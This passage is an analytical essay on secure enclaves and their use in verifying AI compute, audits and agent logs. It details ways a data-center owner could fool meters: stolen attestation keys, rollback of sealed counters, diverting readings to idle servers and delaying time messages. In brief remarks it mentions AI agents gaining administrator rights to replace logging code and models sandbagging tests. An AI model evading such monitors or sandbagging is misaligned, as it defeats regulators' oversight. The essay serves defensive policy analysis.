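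This defense does not help people who relied on the host only because of the enclave. Secret Network gave its master key to servers run by strangers, which it probably would not have done without attestation. A regulator who skips an inspection because a meter's readings are signed is worse off, if the readings are forged, than one who never had the meter.

Vendors have patched nearly every software attack, but systems remain exposed until a patch is released and operators install it. The site defuse.ca advises developers to assume that SGX will have a publicly known flaw in the near future, possibly for 6 to 12 months while Intel prepares a fix. That estimate was realistic, since Intel took about eight months to fix CacheOut.

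The attacks require skill and high privileges. Most of the skill goes into discovering an attack, and others can then reuse the result, as with DDRop's board designs. The Windows researchers wrote a script that creates the false memory addresses, restarts the computer and turns off its antivirus software without further clicks. Enclaves are meant to keep out even administrators, so attacks that need high privileges still count as failures.

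The number of flaws found in a design depends partly on how closely researchers have studied it. In 2023, defuse.ca noted that SEV had been studied much less than SGX. Researchers have published all ten of the table's software and firmware attacks on AMD since then, and five come from one group at ETH Zurich. A longer list of attacks therefore does not prove that AMD's design is worse. But the flaws existed before the group looked for them, so a short list for another design may mean only that nobody has looked yet.

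defuse.ca proposes a test for when to place significant trust in enclaves, at least for less critical uses: wait until researchers find only about one attestation-breaking flaw every three years. The table has four such attacks from 2018 to 2022 and ten from 2024 to 2026. Even if physical attacks don't count, five of the ten remain.

### Is it reasonable to exclude physical access?

Intel and AMD openly exclude attacks on a running machine's memory bus from their threat models, with good reason. Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's post, observes that a processor can hardly protect a whole server against someone who can open it. That would take tamper protection like that in hardware security modules, which are specialized devices for storing keys.

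Large cloud companies make physical attacks difficult in other ways too. The forum review lists armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centers. It argues that an interposer attack there would need a chain of people who know about it, any of whom could report it. *TEE Anchor* also says that guarded data centers are much harder to attack.

The case for excluding physical access from vendors' threat models has weakened as equipment for recording a memory bus has become much cheaper. Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment, writes that the exclusion made sense when recording a bus required million-dollar equipment, though that exaggerates the old cost. Before the 2025 interposer attacks became public, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had called for vendors to include physical access in their threat models.

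The boundary between physical and software attacks also keeps moving:

| Attack that needed hardware | Later attack from software |
|---|---|
| Voltage glitch to extract AMD's root seed (2021) | MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, through the server's management controller (2026) |
| VoltPillager, with a board wired to the voltage regulator (2020) | PMFault, through a second bus that software can reach on some servers (2023) |
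| BadRAM, with $10 of equipment to rewrite a memory module (2024) | The attack on Windows 11, with a script that rewrites unprotected modules (2026) |

The Windows attack is the weakest of these examples for servers, because it concerns consumer memory. The researchers estimate that the unprotected product lines make up more than half of the market for high-performance consumer modules. Still, a vendor that dismisses a flaw because it requires physical access may have to deal with it again a few years later. AMD seems to have accepted this in BadRAM's case. Asad and colleagues note that attestation reports now show whether the server checked for false addresses at start-up.

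Asad and colleagues also argue that the bus attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. The attacks do confirm that AMD described its protection honestly, but not that customers can do without protection against physical attacks.

Customers could easily expect more protection than the vendors promise. Asad and colleagues, who work for Confidential.ai, begin their primer by saying that enclaves replace the operator's policies with "a cryptographic perimeter enforced by silicon". A few pages later they say that customers have to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. In a public cloud the operator normally houses the machine, so customers who don't trust its software still have to trust its technicians. Meta promises that not even Meta can read WhatsApp users' requests to Private Processing, which runs on Meta's own servers. Wilke, a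 specialist, also writes that enclaves aim to protect against attackers with physical access. So Schneier's complaint is fair about how people present enclaves, but not about Intel's and AMD's technical documents.

Anyone who accepts the exclusion needs to know who has the machine, which attestation often does not show. According to the forum review, Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines carry no signature from Google that ties them to its data centers. The reviewer could start Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looks the same, although Google was reportedly working on a fix. Microsoft adds its own signature, and so does Amazon for Nitro, a system that relies on Amazon's hypervisor and has no memory encryption.

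The exclusion is therefore reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud company, knows that the machine is in its data center, and mainly fears intruders or individual employees, but not for one who distrusts the company itself, because the company can send its own technician. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware for confidential virtual machines until 2025, takes a similar view in a comment that the review quotes. Glaze considers it a mistake to promise that customers need not trust the host, and says the technology is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

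If a server's owner is the one being checked, excluding physical attacks leaves out the attacker who matters. All seven physical attacks in the table are then relevant, and six of them have no fix.

### Where Intel's and AMD's records differ

The table lists four software attacks on Intel's technology, all against SGX between 2018 and 2022, and ten on AMD's, from 2023 to 2026. It lists no software attacks on TDX apart from the side channels and single-stepping that both vendors largely leave programmers to defend against.

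Some of this is due to good design, such as Intel's early check for false memory addresses and its block on reading ciphertext. But TDX is newer than SEV-SNP and less well documented. *BreakFAST* says that nobody has fully studied the internal networks of Intel's chips for similar flaws. The evidence suggests that TDX is harder to break from software, but it is too early to be confident.

Intel and AMD also keep their attestation keys in different places. Attackers obtained Intel's by reading enclave memory. AMD's are in its secure processor, so to forge AMD's reports, attackers have had to break into that processor or get it to sign false ones.

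Intel has recovered better from the software attacks, since it could issue new keys after Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak. AMD cannot do the same for Milan because the root seed is exposed.

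## Running measurement code on a host that may be compromised

Governments that regulate AI rely on figures from companies that may have a reason to falsify them. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all depend on self-reported numbers from developers. Several research groups have therefore proposed running measurement code in enclaves on the developers' own machines, though most of them say today's hardware is not secure enough for this.

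### Meters, test harnesses and usage logs

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a compute meter. Counters on the AI chip record clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and code in an enclave collects the counts. The chip signs them with a private key it generated itself. The regulator gets the matching public key before the measurements start, so it can check that a count came from that chip.

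AI chips already have such counters, but their makers intended them for finding slow spots in programs, and the user can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues add that nobody designed the physical security of existing enclaves to withstand an operator the regulator distrusts. Ansari puts on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the chips are in use.

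RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal. Each chip would sign a certificate stating which code and data produced which result. An owner could still delete inconvenient certificates, so the proposal also needs secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would not run without issuing certificates. Secure boot would have to be at least tamper-evident, meaning that nobody could disable it without leaving a trace. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips, or the next generation, meet this standard. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and start-up security.

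A test harness has two secrets to protect. The developer does not want to hand over the model, and the auditor does not want the developer to see the questions and train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, put both into an enclave:

1. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation report. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test code.
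2. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single total score.
3. The enclave publishes a second report in a public log. It ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the test code.
4. When someone later uses the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the tested one and attaches proof of the score to the answer.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, to fit it into memory. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, while the uncompressed model produced 202 on a GPU without an enclave. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%. The certified score therefore understated the full model's ability, and in a test for dangerous abilities, such an error could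 make a model look safer than it is.

Everyone involved has to trust Amazon, which is reasonable if the developer being tested only rents the machine, because Amazon then runs the host. Schnabl and colleagues also say that memory encryption keeps out physical attackers. That is too optimistic after the interposer attacks, and according to the forum review of enclaves, Nitro does not encrypt memory at all. The published protocol also lacks protection against replayed messages and regular key replacement, both of which they say a real system would need.

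Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has used a test harness of this type to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect simple versions to be available soon, but warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

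Usage logs are less developed. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes enclaves that would certify which model produced a given answer. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves, but neither offers this protection through Vertex AI or Bedrock, their services for accessing AI models. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes a narrower certificate showing that an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own) ran its safety filter.

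*Right to History* (2026) presents a log of what AI agents do. A small trusted program records each action in a hash tree, so altering an old entry changes the root. The design treats the agent as untrusted but assumes that the processor and storage work correctly, and it leaves enclaves to future work. If an agent gained administrator rights, it might be able to replace the trusted program, and an enclave would then be an improvement.

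In all these designs, the evidence is only as strong as the enclave, the vendor's attestation service and the list of approved software, which someone has to keep up to date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for a system that assesses funding applications.

### What the code needs from the machine

Meters, harnesses and logs have similar requirements. For each requirement, the table lists published attacks that defeat it and problems that enclaves were never meant to solve.

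| Requirement | Attacks that defeat it | Outside an enclave's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct execution | Plundervolt, VoltPillager, CacheWarp, StackWarp, DDRop | Bugs in the measurement code |
| True inputs | RMPocalypse and similar attacks that let the host change the data in memory | False counts or files that the host supplies |
| A secret signing key | Foreshadow, SGAxe, Skyfall, TEE.fail, MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | A vendor that gives its keys to a government |
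| Counters that cannot go back | CacheWarp, BadRAM, Battering RAM, DDRop | An old sealed file after a restart |
| Trusted time | Changes to an SGX machine's clock by the operating system | Delayed messages from a time server |
| Proof that no report is missing | No attack needed | The host switches the enclave off or blocks its messages |

An enclave can protect a number only after receiving it. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about the small cryptographic modules in some chips, whose signatures don't help if somebody changed the input before it was signed. A meter in the main processor gets its counts from an AI chip over connections that the host controls. Even if the AI chip signs the counts, the regulator has to know which chip signed them, because the attack in TEE.fail passed off a GPU in another computer as the attacker's own.

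Hardware also cannot stop a model from deliberately doing badly in a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that do this, and an enclave would certify the resulting score as genuine. Test harnesses depend more on secrecy than meters do. If a host reads the questions from enclave memory even once, the developer can train on them, and every later score will then be too high, although the enclave computes it correctly.

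A running total has to survive a power cut, so O'Gara and colleagues propose monotonic counters, which can only go up and keep their value without power. A chip could store the value in flash memory, but frequent writes wear out flash, so the chip might save the value only once an hour. A host that cut the power every 59 minutes could then stop the total from ever rising. To prevent this, the researchers suggest a capacitor with enough charge to save the last value when the power fails, or a rule that rounds the count up at every start.

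Measurement code needs a reliable clock because a regulator usually wants to know how much computing took place in a given period. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) explains that on SGX, the operating system can change the processor's time counter whenever it interrupts the enclave. Confidential virtual machines protect the counter better. TDX raises an error if the hypervisor has shifted it, and SEV-SNP has an option that prevents the hypervisor from changing it.

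An enclave can also ask a time server, but the host carries the messages. The enclave notes when it sent its question (T₁) and when the answer arrived (T₄), and the server notes when it received the question (T₂) and when it replied (T₃). The usual estimate of the error in the enclave's clock is

θ = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

Suppose the enclave's clock is correct and a message takes one second each way. The four times are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the estimate is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. If the host holds back the answer for 60 seconds, T₄ becomes 62 and the estimate becomes (1 − 61) / 2 = −30, so the enclave sets its correct clock back by 30 seconds. Rejecting slow answers limits this error only if the host cannot also slow down the clock that measures the delay.

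In the design by Bettinger and colleagues, enclaves on several machines compare their clocks with one another and with an outside time server. The design works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines, so it fails in a data center with a dishonest owner unless some of the machines are elsewhere.

Getting complete reports is the hardest requirement, because the host can always block a report. An enclave can number its reports so that a verifier notices missing ones, but numbering doesn't reveal a machine that never started its meter. O'Gara and colleagues call this problem selective reporting, and add that a developer could spread one training run over several data centers so that no verifier sees the total. A regulator therefore needs an inventory of machines that does not come from the meters.

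### Intruder, operator, owner

The number of these requirements that fail depends on who is attacking. An enclave helps most against an intruder, or an AI agent, that has gained administrator rights on someone else's server. If the machine is fully patched, such an attacker needs an unpublished flaw to steal the meter's key or change its total. The protection is weaker while a known flaw is still waiting for a patch. The attacker can stop the meter, delay its messages or restore an old sealed file without using any flaw, but the server's owner may notice and has no reason to cover it up.

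On AMD servers without the latest fixes, an operator who also controls the firmware can obtain false attestation reports for an altered meter, as in Fabricked and Mior. On Milan servers, no fix prevents forged reports. The risk also depends on the operator's motives, since a hosting company gains little from falsifying a customer's readings unless the customer pays for it.

An owner with physical access can also use interposer attacks, which have no fix, so a perfect patch record is little evidence that an enclave is secure against that owner. Owners can cheat without attacking any enclave, for example by buying servers that they never declare.

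Ansari classifies adversaries by their resources, with commercial companies attacking mainly through software, well-funded groups trying some physical attacks, and only states taking chips apart in specialized laboratories. These divisions no longer seem reliable, at least for server processors. Five months after Ansari's paper, researchers published DDRop, a physical attack that uses $159 of parts, which any company that owns AI servers can afford.

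### A meter on 1,000 servers

Suppose a company has agreed to use no more than 600,000 server-hours in a 30-day month. It owns 1,000 servers and secretly runs them all around the clock:

1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 server-hours

On each server, a meter in a confidential virtual machine counts the hours of work, seals its running total to disk and signs readings for the regulator. The company has to hide 120,000 of those hours.

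If the regulator accepts reports from any genuine chip, the company needs to steal only one server's attestation key. With that key, it can forge 1,000 attestation reports, each describing the approved meter and containing a new public key whose private key the company holds. It can then sign readings of 20 hours a day for every server, which add up to exactly 600,000 hours, and send them to the regulator in place of the real meters' readings.

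If the regulator keeps a list of the 1,000 chips and accepts one meter from each, a stolen key can falsify only its own chip's reading, by at most 720 hours. The company now has to steal at least

120,000 ÷ 720 ≈ 167 keys

TEE.fail reportedly took 15 minutes, so attacking 167 machines at that rate would take about 42 hours, plus the time to open them. That is still practical for a motivated owner, but an inspector might find any of the 167 machines.

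The company can also use a rollback attack, which lowers the reported total without tampering with any key or enclave. The software, signature and seal are all genuine. For example, a meter's total is 480 hours after 20 days. The company shuts down the virtual machine, replaces the sealed file with a copy from day 15, when the total was 360, and restarts the machine. The meter resumes from 360 and reaches 600 by the end of the month. If the company does this on all 1,000 servers, the total is again exactly 600,000.

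The regulator can block this by collecting a reading every day, because a total that falls from 480 to 360 is obviously wrong. The company can then withhold the readings from days 16 to 20 and say that the server was switched off. It can spread these false outages over the month, so that about 167 servers seem to be off at any time. To expose the false outages, the regulator needs evidence from outside the meters that the servers were running.

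In a diversion attack, the company routes the regulator's requests for readings from 167 busy servers to 167 idle spare machines. The spare machines have genuine chips, so the company doesn't need a stolen attestation key. They run the approved meter, which correctly reports that they were idle. The other 833 servers report 833 × 720 = 599,760 hours, just under the limit. A list of approved chips helps only if somebody has checked in person that each listed chip is in the server it is supposed to measure. Otherwise the company can put the spare machines on the list from the start.

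### Patches, keys and a second vendor

Checking versions promptly is the easiest remedy, if the verifier sets its own minimum versions and does not wait out the vendor's grace periods. Unlike CyberLink with its film player, a regulator can also keep accepting readings from an unpatched server, treat them as unproven, and inspect that server first.

Short-lived keys limit the damage when a thief steals a key from a single virtual machine. If the regulator certifies a new signing key for each meter every morning, after a fresh attestation, a key stolen through Skyfall works for one day, so the thief can hide at most 24 hours of work on that server, compared with 720 if the key lasts all month. Daily certification does not stop a thief who has the chip's attestation key, or AMD's root seed, from having a new key certified every day.

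Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that each party can choose which result to trust. This makes forgery harder but leaks more likely. Say that the host has a 10% chance of possessing a working attack on each of two products, and that the attacks are unrelated. The chance that it can forge both results is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

while the chance that it can read the hidden questions from at least one enclave is

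1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

For a harness, this is a poor tradeoff unless the auditor uses different questions on each vendor's machine. The attacks are also related, since TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD servers.

Using a second vendor does help if one vendor is dishonest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a chip maker and a spy agency could together produce valid attestations for an enclave that does not exist, and that nothing in the design would prevent it. With two vendors, both would have to take part. But Intel and AMD are both American companies, so a foreign government might not regard them as independent.

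O'Gara and colleagues suggest similar diversity across a whole fleet, so that an attack on one AI chip design affects only some of the chips. They also note that data centers replace AI chips about every three years, so attackers have to start again if the maker has fixed the old flaws.

Some researchers try to make enclaves tolerate flaws. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026) modifies a processor so that it marks sensitive data and tracks it through every computation. If a bug in the enclave's code tries to send marked data outside by an unapproved route, the hardware blocks it. Programs ran about 6% slower on average. The design does not cover physical attacks or a host that switches the enclave off. Because it is meant to stop leaks, it would protect a harness's questions better than a meter's total.

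### Checks outside the enclave

Baker and colleagues see a basic problem with using the same chip to do AI work and to check it. The chip's maker has to choose between speed and security, and a flaw may be impossible to repair without replacing the chip. They therefore also propose separate devices, which both sides could examine before installation. Some would record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and others would measure power use.

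In the example, power use would expose the fraud. Suppose a busy server draws 10 kW and an idle one 4 kW. If every server works 24 hours a day, the data center uses 7,200 MWh in a month. The forged readings claim 20 hours of work and 4 idle hours, which would use

1,000 × 30 × (20 × 10 + 4 × 4) = 6,480,000 kWh

or 6,480 MWh. The electricity bill is 11% too high for the readings. The check works equally well against key theft and rollback, because it does not depend on the meters. To defeat it, the company would have to falsify the electricity supply as well.

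Power measurements are much weaker evidence if the limit applies only to AI training, because the company can claim the servers were running weather simulations. Ansari notes that power use alone is not enough to distinguish the two, and that there is no published estimate of how often such a check would raise a false alarm.

A verifier can check what the servers were doing by repeating part of the work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector would check that retraining from the record leads to the saved copies. The chip's firmware makes the copies, so the scheme still depends on attestation to show that the owner has not replaced the firmware. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might fake a record of training that never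 took place, which a verifier would need further tests to catch.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares methods of checking a computation by whom the verifier must trust. If several providers run the same computation, one honest provider is enough to expose a wrong result. Replaying saved stages of a training run takes little compute but gives only statistical evidence. Cryptographic proofs require no trust in the hardware, but the compute needed to generate them is still the main obstacle.

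Baker and colleagues warn that a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheater will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. Electricity bills for the declared data center would not reveal 167 servers in another building. A regulator would need sales records, informants or other sources to find those.

### Seals and random inspections

Inspectors do not have to examine every server. If a fraction *f* of the servers show signs of tampering and inspectors choose *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

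1 − (1 − f)^k

With 5% of the servers tampered with and 50 inspected, this gives 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Other cases from the example show how much depends on the number of servers that the company has to touch:

| Servers with signs of tampering | Inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 50 | 92% |
| 167 of 1,000 | 10 | 84% |
| 167 of 1,000 | 50 | Over 99.9% |

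The first row describes a company that steals one key and uses it for everything. Random inspections would probably miss this, so they are of little use until the regulator ties each meter to a particular chip. Once the regulator has that list of chips, the company has to tamper with many servers, and inspections are likely to catch it.

The formula assumes that an inspector who opens a tampered server always recognizes it. If inspectors notice tampering only half the time, the chance of catching it when 5% of servers are tampered with and 50 are inspected falls from 92% to 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72%. They would have to inspect about 101 servers to get back to 92%. The real detection rate may be lower than half, because a company can remove an interposer after stealing a key, and the server will look normal. An attack on the firmware through the management controller leaves no physical mark,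 so inspectors would have to read the flash chip, and a careful owner might have restored the original contents.

Seals help because they show that someone has opened the case, whatever they did inside. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures with a mesh of fine wires that detects drilling and makes the device erase its keys. In another design, the device computes its key from small manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so opening it destroys the key. Engineers developed most of these methods for small, cool devices such as smartcards. AI chips use hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure for them has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

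*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice, random timing and video surveillance, so that the owner has no time to prepare. An owner can still deceive inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to look for signs of tampering on the labels. They also suggest that regulators ask owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, because a dummy chip would not fool them for long.

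### How proponents answer

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be valuable even if a determined cheater can evade it, as long as it makes cheating more expensive. Shavit's proposal rests on a similar idea. It assumes a "covert adversary", a company that would like to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. Even a fairly modest risk of discovery may deter such a company.

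The size of the penalty matters too. If cheating is worth $10 million and the company simply weighs gains against expected losses, a 92% chance of discovery deters it when the penalty exceeds

$10 million ÷ 0.92 ≈ $10.9 million

At a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. An imperfect meter can therefore deter fraud if the regulator has a realistic estimate of the chance of detecting it. A regulator that believes a signed reading cannot be false will set the penalty too low and inspect too rarely.

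Ansari accepts that nobody can make a meter tamper-proof and proposes instead that, as in nuclear inspections, an attack should leave evidence that someone can find later. This is a sensible goal, but today's enclaves do not meet it, because attacks such as Foreshadow leave nothing in the usual logs. The evidence would have to come from seals, cameras and power meters, so the proposal works only if regulators pay for those as well.

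Ansari also argues that physical attacks on thousands of chips are too expensive even for a state. That is convincing for attacks that cut into the silicon, but much less so for attacks that use interposers. The argument also fails if the regulator has set up its verification so that one stolen key is enough to defeat it.

Baker and colleagues say existing security features may be good enough, and they think better ones are feasible with a major effort, though the cost could be high. They calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is one reason they are interested in devices that regulators can attach to existing servers.

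Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often use physical access in place of missing technology. Inspectors could start now by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any. The owner, or the owner's government, would have to let the inspectors in, but no secure enclave is needed.
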